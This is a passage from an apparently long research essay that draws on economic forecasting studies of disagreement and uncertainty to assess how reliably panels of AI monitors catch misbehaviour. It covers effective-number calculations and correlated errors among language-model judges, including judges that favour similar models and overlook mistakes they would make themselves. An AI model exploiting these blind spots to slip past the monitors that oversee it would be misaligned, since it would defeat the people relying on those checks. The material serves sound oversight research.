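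What forecasters disagree about may matter too. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026) found that disagreement about the type of shock affecting the economy was negatively correlated with standard measures of macroeconomic uncertainty. Similarly, monitors can disagree about which rule an agent broke even when they are all sure that it broke one.

### Calm periods and turbulent periods

Lahiri and Sheng's results suggest that disagreement is a reliable measure of uncertainty in calm periods, while Boero and colleagues' results suggest that it is reliable in turbulent ones. Rich and colleagues call these findings contradictory. But both sides use "reliability" to discuss two separate questions, whether disagreement makes up most of uncertainty and whether it rises and falls with uncertainty. Separating these questions removes much of the conflict. None of these studies resolves the dispute this way,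 so what follows is an inference from comparing them.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Each column lists four quarters.

| | Calm year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.43 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 | 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, 2.2 |
| Disagreement as a share of uncertainty | 81% | 27% |
| Correlation | −0.32 | above 0.99 |

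In the calm year, disagreement stayed close to uncertainty, but its small movements were a misleading guide to changes in uncertainty. In the crisis year, disagreement understated uncertainty by almost three quarters, though it still rose and fell when uncertainty did.

Lahiri and Sheng argue from theory that disagreement makes up almost all of the uncertainty when shared shocks are small. Boero and colleagues' correlations concern whether disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together, so both can be right. Boero and colleagues' own conclusion fits this reading, since they consider disagreement a useful proxy for uncertainty when it fluctuates widely, but not when it varies only a little from quarter to quarter.

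Measurement error makes the same pattern more likely. Suppose disagreement and uncertainty moved in step, but researchers measured each with unrelated noise with a variance of 1. If the real movements had a variance of 0.25, the correlation between the measured values would be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If a crisis raised that variance from 0.25 to 4, the correlation would rise to 4/5 = 0.8, although the underlying relationship hadn't changed.

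Some of the conflict remains, because Lahiri and Sheng's slopes are evidence about movement and were higher in the calm decades. The shrinking forecast horizon may account for this, since it makes both measures fall together every year, even when nothing happens. Boero and colleagues and Rich and colleagues both removed this effect by holding the horizon fixed, and neither group found a dependable link in quiet years. Testing this explanation would require re-estimating the American slopes separately at each horizon.

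Noise can't easily explain the negative European correlations either, because it pulls a positive correlation towards zero but shouldn't push it well below. In three of Rich and colleagues' four pre-crisis regressions for inflation, the slope was more than two and a half standard errors below zero. That period had only 34 quarters, too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results count against the idea that a stable positive link always exists and is just hard to detect.

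The size of disagreement in the crisis also fits poorly with Lahiri and Sheng's account. If turbulence mainly increases shared shocks, disagreement should become a smaller part of uncertainty. But Boero and colleagues found that disagreement grew faster than the uncertainty forecasters stated. Forecasters may have underestimated the shared shocks, so that their stated uncertainty rose too little.

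Rich and colleagues object on practical grounds to any rule that depends on the period. They argue that a substitute for uncertainty has to work on average, across all conditions, because people use it that way. This is fair if the user can't tell which conditions apply. But Boero and colleagues' condition is that disagreement itself has moved a lot, which anyone with the survey can see. An operator of monitors could similarly ignore small differences in disagreement among routine transcripts and take large jumps seriously.

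### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic gave economists a new turbulent period to study. In the United States, nearly everyone underestimated the surge. *Who Saw It Coming?*, a 2026 paper on the episode, averages the forecasts for 2021 that each group made during that year.

| Source of the forecast | Average forecast of 2021 inflation |
|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
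| Federal Reserve policymakers | 3.83% |
| Blue Chip survey of economists | 3.37% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of businesses | 2.82% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |

All of these were well below the actual figure, even though forecasters had seen most of the year's inflation by the fourth quarter. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), disagreement rose along with the forecasts because some forecasters gave more weight than others to the new data. Most groups started revising their forecasts upwards only in the second half of 2021, when the surge was well under way. Higher disagreement therefore seems to have been a reaction to the surge, and it came too late to serve as an early warning.

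Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, analyses the ECB's survey with data that now run to 2026. While the consensus inflation forecast is below the ECB's 2% target, the average forecaster's stated variance doesn't change with it. Above the target, the variance rises by about 0.86 for every percentage point increase in the consensus. Disagreement follows a similar pattern, rising by about 1.03 per point. By these estimates, an increase in the consensus from 2% to 3.5% adds about 1.3 to the average stated variance and 1.5 to disagreement.

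This supports Boero and colleagues' view that the two measures move together when conditions change a lot. It also helps explain why earlier European studies found so little. Before 2020, the consensus forecast was above the target in only nine of 84 survey rounds, so researchers had little data from the conditions in which both measures rise.

Disagreement made up 27% of the variance of the pooled forecast, and stated individual uncertainty the other 73%. Disagreement's share grows as expected inflation moves above the target, because disagreement rises faster than individual uncertainty. Its share also grew in Britain during the financial crisis. These figures are rough for 2022 and 2023, when many forecasters chose an open-ended top range and Vansteenberghe had to assume how far it extended. That assumption affects both measures because they come from the same densities.

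The results also suggest that disagreement and stated uncertainty are linked mainly because both vary with the distance between the consensus forecast and the target, rather than because one causes the other. That distance, with separate slopes above and below the target, explains about 70% of the variation in stated uncertainty, and disagreement rises with it. Someone who already knows the consensus forecast may therefore learn much less from disagreement than the raw correlation implies.

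Similarly, monitors' disagreement and stated uncertainty can both be larger when a panel's mean suspicion score is near 0.5 than when it is close to 0 or 1. An operator who finds that disagreement predicts mistakes should check that it still does among transcripts with similar mean scores.

The relationship isn't stable over time, either. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) finds that American forecasters' stated variance rose by 0.49 for each percentage point of expected inflation between 1968 and 1991, when expected inflation was between 2% and 4.5%. Since 1992 it has risen by only 0.11. Vansteenberghe attributes the change to the Federal Reserve's greater credibility, because people no longer doubt that it will try to control inflation. A formula fitted to the 1970s and 1980s to predict uncertainty would have been badly wrong afterwards.

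Disagreement and uncertainty diverged again once inflation came down. Vansteenberghe finds that European forecasters' stated standard deviations have since been about 12% higher than the distance from the target would predict. The Banque de France, using the same survey through the end of 2025, describes less disagreement but heightened uncertainty. After the 2008 crisis, too, forecasters came back into agreement while their stated uncertainty stayed high.

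These two episodes suggest, though only weakly, that increases and decreases in disagreement should be treated differently. Sharp increases have come with greater stated uncertainty, but a return to agreement hasn't shown that the uncertainty was over.

### Stated uncertainty and actual errors

Almost all of these studies compare disagreement with the uncertainty forecasters state. An operator of AI monitors wants to know how likely a judgement is to be wrong, so it also matters whether forecasters' stated uncertainty matches their actual errors.

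One way to check is to measure coverage, which is how often outcomes fall within the forecasters' stated ranges. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, the ranges they give a 90% probability should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. If the ranges contain it less often, the forecasters are overconfident. Clements and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Several studies of the American and European surveys found overconfidence. Another study of the American survey found that forecasters were underconfident up to one year ahead and overconfident about the following year. Research on four central banks' own inflation forecasts found the same pattern of underconfidence at short horizons and overconfidence at long ones. In these cases the forecasters' stated uncertainty increased with the horizon, but not by enough.

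Rich and colleagues checked whether European forecasters made larger errors after quarters in which they had stated more uncertainty. They found no relationship for inflation or growth, whether or not they corrected for the forecasts' average bias. The size of the errors varied far more than stated uncertainty, with a standard deviation almost seven times as large for inflation and more than ten times as large for growth.

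The result from Rich and colleagues is weaker evidence against stated uncertainty than it appears. Suppose forecasters' stated variances were exactly right, at 0.2 in half of all quarters and 0.3 in the other half, and their errors were normally distributed. Individual errors vary so much by chance that the stated variance would still explain only about 2% of the variation in squared errors. Rich and colleagues had 49 quarters of inflation forecasts, far too few to detect an effect of that size. Their result is consistent with stated uncertainty being useless, but also with it being accurate and changing little.

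A comparison with past errors is more informative. Clements and colleagues describe a 2018 study that built simple density forecasts for the United States from the survey's past errors, without any information about current conditions. The forecasters' densities were generally no more informative than these. The equivalent for an operator would be finding that a monitor's confidence on a particular transcript is no more informative than its overall error rate.

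During the euro area's inflation surge, forecasters' errors were much larger than their stated uncertainty implied. The consensus forecast for the year ahead never exceeded 5.1%, while inflation peaked at 10.6%. Vansteenberghe's estimates imply that when the consensus is near 2%, the average forecaster's standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points. Under a normal distribution, a 90% range would then extend about one point on each side. If we extend the estimates to a consensus of 5%, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points and the range ends just below 8%, so a typical range would have missed the peak even in the round with the highest forecasts and the widest stated uncertainty.

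Disagreement and stated uncertainty both rose in this period, but they were still far too low for the size of the panel's error, because the forecasters shared the largest part of it. A study comparing the two measures would nevertheless count the period as evidence that disagreement tracks uncertainty.

Research on AI judges can avoid part of this problem by comparing disagreement with mistakes directly, as Kohli did with unanimous and divided panels. Grouping many cases also reduces the noise that limited Rich and colleagues. Whether a single verdict was right is weak evidence of whether the panel's uncertainty was appropriate, but error rates across hundreds of cases can show whether mistakes are more common when disagreement is high.

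## Why forecasters agree or differ for reasons other than uncertainty

The correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty varies widely between surveys, partly because disagreement also depends on how much information forecasters share, who is on the panel, what employers reward and how the questionnaire records the answers. Any of these can change while the future stays just as hard to predict.

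### Shared and private information

Forecasters who all rely on the same information will agree, even if the information is poor. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) models this for analysts who forecast a company's earnings. Each analyst combines public information with a private signal that no other analyst sees. The public information has precision a and each private signal has precision b, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.

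An analyst's best forecast is an average weighted by precision:

forecast = (a × public estimate + b × private signal)/(a + b)

The public estimate's error has a variance of 1/a and a weight of a/(a + b), so it adds a/(a + b)² to the variance of the forecast's error. Every analyst makes this part of the error. The private signal's error adds b/(a + b)² in the same way, but it differs from one analyst to the next. This gives

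uncertainty = a/(a + b)² + b/(a + b)² = 1/(a + b)

disagreement = b/(a + b)²

The table holds the public precision at 1 and varies the private precision.

| Private precision (b) | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Analysts who have no private information agree completely, yet they are the least certain. As their private signals improve, they disagree more at first, even though each becomes more accurate. Once the private signals are more precise than the public information, disagreement shrinks again because everyone gets close to the truth. The same disagreement of 0.09 can therefore occur with an uncertainty of either 0.9 or 0.1.

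Better public information reduces both uncertainty and disagreement. If b stays at 1 while a rises from 0 to 1 to 9, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 and disagreement falls from 1 to 0.25 to 0.01. So in this model, disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty when cases differ in the quality of the evidence everyone shares, but it can be a bad one when they differ in what individuals know.

Some evidence from company analysts fits the model. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren sorted analysts' revisions into five types by how the analysts weighed public signals. When a company's analysts were a more varied mix of types, their forecasts were more dispersed and the average forecast was more accurate. Barron and colleagues cite a study by Byard that used their model to estimate how much of analysts' total precision came from private information. The share was 20% a year before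 companies announced their annual earnings and 56% just before. In the model, this share equals disagreement's share of uncertainty, so disagreement would have risen from a fifth of the uncertainty to more than half.

The model also limits disagreement. For a given a, disagreement is largest when b equals a, when it is a quarter of the uncertainty that public information alone would leave. In a doctoral thesis on analysts' forecasts, le Bell found more disagreement than private information could produce in theory, especially when companies had negative earnings. Le Bell suggests that in such cases higher disagreement might indicate higher uncertainty after all.

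One possible explanation is that analysts trust their private signals too much. When b is 1/9, the right weight on the private signal is 10%. If analysts gave it 50%, disagreement would be 2.25 and uncertainty 2.5, far above the 0.09 and 0.9 in the table. Disagreement would then be a useful warning, because it would come from people relying on weak evidence. Economists haven't settled whether forecasters give private signals too much weight. *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement* (Clements, 2022) cites two studies that found over-reaction to new information and one that found under-reaction.

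Monitors that share a base model, a prompt and a transcript are like analysts with no private information, who can agree completely even when they know very little.

### Lasting differences between forecasters

Studies of panel averages can't show whether the forecasters who disagree are also the ones who feel unsure. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, studied individual respondents to the ECB's survey from 1999 to 2017. They measured each respondent's disagreement as the average distance between their point forecast and everyone else's, and their stated uncertainty as the interquartile range of their density forecast. They estimated how much of the variation in each measure came from lasting differences between respondents and how much from differences between survey rounds.

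| Source of variation | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty, between respondents | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| Stated uncertainty, between rounds | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Disagreement, between respondents | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Disagreement, between rounds | 44% | 29% | 36% |

Forecasters differ in how uncertain they say they are largely out of personal habit. Of the forecasters in the most uncertain quarter of the panel for growth, 75% were in that quarter again in the next round. The equivalent figure for disagreement was 33%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

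Rich and Tracy found almost no link between disagreement and stated uncertainty, which is unsurprising because the two measures vary for different reasons. A person's disagreement score explained 0.6% of the variation in stated uncertainty for growth, 0.5% for inflation and 0.1% for unemployment. A second score, comparing density forecasts instead of point forecasts, explained 5% to 10%, but less than 3% after they allowed for lasting differences between people and between rounds.

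The link was about as weak in 1999–2007 as in 2010–2017, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether conditions are calm or turbulent. A panel's total disagreement could still rise with its average uncertainty. In a crisis, all the forecasters could become less certain and their forecasts could spread further apart, even if those furthest from the average were no less sure than the rest.

Some forecasters also habitually disagree with the average. Clements studied the 50 most regular respondents to the US survey between 1990 and 2017 and scored how far their forecasts of consumption, investment and output were from the average. Because these variables tend to move together, someone who is above average on one and below average on another gets a higher score than someone who is equally far above average on both. The first combination implies an unusual view of how the economy works. This adjustment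 made little difference to the results.

For forecasts of the current quarter, about half of the respondents had disagreement scores that differed from a typical forecaster's at the 10% significance level. People who were far from the average in the first half of the period also tended to be far from it in the second. When Clements corrected each forecast using the forecaster's past errors, the evidence for lasting differences in accuracy weakened, but the same people still tended to be far from the average. Total disagreement in any round therefore depends partly on who responds.

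The contrarians were less accurate than the others, which counts against the idea that they had better private information. Rich and Tracy found the same in the European survey (*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, 2017). After adjusting for some rounds being harder than others, disagreement with other forecasters predicted a person's accuracy better than stated uncertainty did. For point forecasts, stated uncertainty didn't predict accuracy at all. Forecasters who disagreed more also revised their forecasts by larger amounts in the next round.

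This finding gives more support to using disagreement as a sign of error than the near-zero link with stated uncertainty does. But it is partly arithmetic, because moving away from the average forecast increases a forecaster's expected squared error unless the move tends to be towards the truth. The finding also concerns which forecaster is likely to be wrong, whereas most of the variation in accuracy came from some rounds being easier or harder for everyone.

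Among monitors, disagreement could likewise change because an operator replaced one habitually suspicious member of the panel, with no change in the transcripts.

### Careers and reputations

Forecasters may also publish something other than their best estimate, because an analyst who is wrong alone is judged more harshly than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that employers were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

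Small adjustments of this kind can have a large effect on disagreement. Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 2%, 3% and 4%, so that the variance of their forecasts is 0.67. If each moves halfway towards the average, they publish 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%, and the variance falls to 0.17. If they instead exaggerate their differences by half, they publish 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%, and the variance rises to 1.5. Measured disagreement is nine times as large when they exaggerate, although the forecasters know the same things and the average forecast hasn't changed.

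Researchers have found that some forecasters shift their forecasts towards the consensus and others shift theirs away from it. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann studied forecasts of housing starts in several countries and found that forecasters scattered away from the consensus. Their test compares forecasts with the consensus and the outcome. An honest forecaster who goes above the consensus should be too high about half the time, while one who exaggerates will be too high more often. In Canada and the United States, stronger scattering went with less accurate forecasts, so some of the disagreement there was noise forecasters added themselves.

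*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reaches the opposite conclusion for company analysts, finding strong evidence that they have an incentive to herd. It uses mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment, because a merger changes how many analysts follow a company for reasons that may have little to do with the company's prospects. In theory, adding forecasters reduces dispersion if each gains from staying close to the others, and increases it if each gains from standing out. The two tests measure different things, so the conflict may be partly due to method, but we can't assume in advance whether incentives draw forecasts together or push them apart.

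Forecasters' tendency to herd may also change with conditions. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found scattering in most industrial economies and herding in a group of emerging ones, which they connect with more frequent crises there. Forecasters also tended to herd when uncertainty was high, which would reduce disagreement when it is most needed as a warning. But disagreement in Britain and the euro area rose sharply in the 2008 crisis, so herding there can at most have made the rise smaller.

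Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience and better past accuracy were more likely to make bold forecasts. The contrarians in the US survey, by contrast, were inaccurate. Together, these findings suggest that a dissenter's record is a better guide to whether a bold forecast is posturing than the size of the dissent.

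Incentives can also create errors that disagreement doesn't reveal. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career prospects than equally accurate colleagues. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. If all analysts respond to the same reward, their forecasts rise together and the spread between them stays the same.

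AI monitors have no career incentives, but similar effects could arise if they read one another's verdicts before giving their own or if developers trained them to match the majority.

### False movements from the questionnaire

Forecasts sometimes differ for reasons other than the forecasters' views. In the second quarter of 2003, one respondent to the ECB's survey predicted that inflation in the second year ahead would be −1.0%, while all the other forecasts were between 1.25% and 2.5%. Rich and colleagues don't think this was a typing error, because the respondent's density forecast also gave deflation a substantial probability.

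That one answer made disagreement jump and measured uncertainty drop. Suppose 44 forecasters predict 1.8% and one predicts −1.0%. The outlier alone produces a variance of 0.17, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points across all 45 forecasts. The variance of the pooled forecast should rise by the same amount. But Rich and colleagues estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to the panel's average probabilities, and one person's answer barely changed the curve. Subtracting the much larger disagreement from a nearly unchanged variance therefore gave a lower estimate of uncertainty. The interquartile ranges hardly changed.

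In the first quarter of 2009, a badly placed answer band had a similar effect on the growth forecasts. The lowest band on the form was "−1% or less", and many forecasters expected growth well below that. The panel put more than 60% of its total probability in that band and over 90% in the lowest three. The density forecasts therefore looked narrow and confident during a worldwide recession, while the point forecasts, which had no lower limit, spread out. Using the interquartile range did not help this time, and measured uncertainty fell under both methods as disagreement spiked.

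Rich and colleagues left both observations out of the affected comparisons. The ECB added ten lower bands for growth in the next round, but that made the two rounds hard to compare at a time when forecasters' views were changing quickly.

Forecasters can also disagree because some made their forecasts before the latest news. *Dispersion in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts as a Measure of Uncertainty* (1998) found that the dispersion of analysts' forecasts was a useful indicator of uncertainty about future earnings, and the evidence was clearest when forecasts that were probably out of date were excluded. Some of the weak results in other studies may therefore be due to poor data as well as a weak relationship.

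A panel of monitors would have the same problem as the 2009 survey if the monitors' scale stopped at 10 and they all gave both a minor breach and a serious attack a 10.

### Inferring uncertainty from past errors

Since disagreement alone can mislead, Barron and colleagues add the squared error of the average forecast to it, as in the equation from Lahiri and colleagues. For N analysts, this gives

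uncertainty = (1 − 1/N) × disagreement + expected squared error of the average forecast

The factor in brackets is there because disagreement is calculated by dividing by N − 1. The shared part of the uncertainty is calculated as the squared error of the average minus disagreement/N. The subtraction removes the individual errors that haven't cancelled out in a small panel.

These formulas can recover how precise analysts' information is. Suppose five analysts have a disagreement of 0.25 and their average forecast has an expected squared error of 0.30. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.5, and the shared part is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Dividing the shared part by the square of uncertainty gives the precision of their public information, and dividing the disagreement by the same number gives the precision of their private information. Both are 1. Disagreement alone wouldn't be enough to work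 this out, because panels with quite different levels of knowledge can have the same disagreement.

The formulas need averages over many forecasts, as Barron and colleagues stress. Suppose five analysts forecast earnings per share of $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10. If earnings turn out to be $1.70, the formulas give an uncertainty of 0.095, about 93% of it shared. If earnings turn out to be exactly $2.00, the same forecasts give an uncertainty of 0.005 and a shared part of −25%, which is impossible. The analysts knew no more in the second case and were just lucky.

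Lahiri and Sheng object that the method measures uncertainty at the time of the forecast using errors that nobody knows until the earnings come out. They instead estimate the shared variance from the errors of earlier average forecasts, using a statistical model in which the variance can change over time, and then add current disagreement. Their measure will be slow to register a new kind of shock.

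The objection matters much less for an audit, which measures how a panel of monitors performed on cases whose truth is now known. Suppose an operator reviews the scores that five monitors gave to 100 confirmed cases of misbehaviour. Disagreement averages 0.02 and the squared error of the mean score averages 0.30. A typical monitor's squared error is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.316. About 94% of that (0.296) is shared among the monitors, so adding more of the same kind would barely reduce the error of the mean score.

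An audit should also treat bias differently from how research on analysts does. Barron and colleagues want to measure the information analysts have, so they warn that optimism inflates the estimate of uncertainty unless researchers measure the bias and remove it. An operator should leave the bias in, because a panel that is consistently too lenient makes real mistakes. Herding is harder to deal with, because public and private information are hard to tell apart if analysts copy one another. Barron and colleagues leave open how much this distorts their measures.

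The audit can't show whether a new transcript is one of the panel's mistakes, because the formula needs the correct answer for that transcript too. It can only provide an error rate for similar cases.

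## Measuring how independent a set of monitors is

An audit of labelled cases can also show how independent a panel's monitors are. The usual measure is the effective number of monitors, which is how many monitors with unrelated errors would provide the same information as the panel. For a panel of nine AI judges, this number can be about two.

### From labelled cases to an effective number

The calculation has four steps.

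1. Collect cases whose true status somebody has established, and run every monitor on all of them.
2. For each monitor, record a 1 for every case it got wrong and a 0 for every case it got right.
3. For each pair of monitors, calculate the correlation between their two lists of 0s and 1s.
4. Average the correlations over all pairs. With k monitors and an average correlation of r, the effective number is k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

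The correlation compares how often two monitors are wrong together with how often that would happen by chance. If the monitors are wrong on shares p and q of the cases, and both are wrong on a share b, it is

(b − pq)/√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of the same 100 cases of misbehaviour. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 4 cases that both monitors miss. If there are 10 such cases instead, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375.

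If the errors of all k monitors have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the panel's average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single monitor's error. For n monitors with uncorrelated errors, it would be 1/n times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli measured an average correlation (r) of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula, which Kohli took from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, gives an effective number of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, twenty judges would be equivalent to 2.37 independent ones and a hundred to 2.52. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, about 2.6, however many judges an operator adds.

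An operator should calculate the correlation between monitors' errors separately for misbehaviour and for harmless cases. Suppose two monitors each miss half of all misbehaviour and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, and their errors are unrelated within each group. If half of the labelled cases are misbehaviour and the operator pools them all, the correlation is 0.32, only because both monitors err more often on misbehaviour than on harmless cases.

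Large differences in accuracy between monitors can distort the result in the other direction, making a panel look more independent than it is. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes an average of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw errors only if their variances are equal. Suppose one monitor misses 5 of 100 cases, and another misses those 5 and 15 more. The second monitor catches nothing that the first doesn't, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.46, which gives an effective number of 1.37.

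A reliable estimate also requires enough labelled cases. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made about 65 errors. A monitor that is wrong on 5% of cases would need about 1,300 cases to make that many errors.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's judges came from seven model families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They judged the 1,000 sentence pairs described earlier, which came from a dataset called MNLI, and 1,000 items from each of two related datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Kohli treated the human majority's label as correct, and sampled equally from items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many were ambiguous. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers.

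| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

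The majority vote beat the best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. But an operator would need labelled cases to know which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges' errors were independent.

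On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such failures would have been less than one. The judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Monitors that answer yes or no have only one wrong answer, so they always agree when they are all wrong.

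Some of the judges' errors may coincide because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which humans disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06, far below the observed 0.391. However, the test can't detect items that are easy for people but hard for language models. The judges also shared a tendency to wrongly label items as contradictions. Half of the mistakes on the 51 items were of this kind, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of the dataset.

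Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' outputs more random all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict raised the correlation to 0.456 and cut the effective number to 1.94. The accuracy of the majority vote also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%. Operators may have good reasons to ask monitors to explain their verdicts, but doing so probably won't make the monitors' errors more independent.

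Human panels did better, with effective numbers of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. This comparison favours the humans for two reasons, so the true gap between people and models is probably smaller. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100, so the human figure doesn't include any habits that particular annotators carry from one item to the next. The correct answer was also whatever most annotators chose, so all ten simulated humans could hardly ever be wrong together.

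Even so, disagreement within the AI panel was informative. Unanimous verdicts were more accurate than split ones, and the entropy of the votes had a correlation of −0.34 with whether the majority was right. Squaring this suggests that disagreement accounted for about 12% of the variation in correctness. The judges also tended to split on the items where people did, with a correlation of 0.30. A panel equivalent to two independent votes can therefore still help to find harder items.

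### Mixing model families

Choosing monitors from different companies did little to make them more independent in Kohli's study. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. The best judges also tended to fail on the same hard items. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, which implies that the average correlation rose to about 0.44.

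For comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mix of standard benchmarks and on a harder set of questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations.

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
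| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Mixing families lowered the correlation every time, but usually by less than 0.1. With Kohli's figures, five judges would be equivalent to 1.8 independent judges if they came from one family and 2.0 if they came from five. With the figures from *SynthAVE*, they would be equivalent to 1.6 and 2.1. The difference may be larger in *SynthAVE* because its configurations varied prompts as well as models, and a model is likely to make similar mistakes when given two different prompts. The *SynthAVE* panel had an effective number of only about 2.6 but still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful.

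Company names may also be a poor guide to which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide that doesn't need labelled cases. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how much more a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately. A larger extra reduction means the responses share more structure. They then subtracted the amount expected from the responses' length and mix of characters alone.

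Pairs of models with less shared structure gave fewer identical wrong answers on all ten of Tieman and Markou's benchmarks, but the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. Differences in what the responses meant didn't predict fewer shared errors. Panels of five models chosen by this method gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels chosen at random. The method would be useful to operators with few confirmed cases, but Tieman and Markou leave tests on agents to future work.

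### Better models make more of the same mistakes

The largest studies of shared errors compare ordinary question-answering models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On average, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

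Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predicted this overlap. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also overlapped more than two average models, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and about 13.5 on Helm.

This measure can't be applied to monitors that answer yes or no, because two wrong answers to such a question always match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that can:

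(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement here is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones but unrelated errors. The measure can distinguish pairs of monitors that have the same raw agreement rate. For example, if two monitors are equally accurate and agree on 90.5% of cases, they score 0 if their errors are unrelated and 0.62 if they are wrong together on 10% of cases.

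Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Overlap rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of the rise. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors comes from questions whose official answer is wrong, and accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer to these questions and be marked wrong.

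Both studies also found that shared errors affect how models judge each other. In Kim and colleagues' test, a judge accepted a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A monitor that resembles the model it watches may likewise overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

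A monitor that works differently from the others may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and answers, and checked whether three language-model judges had made the same errors.

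| | Errors repeated by the language-model judges | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

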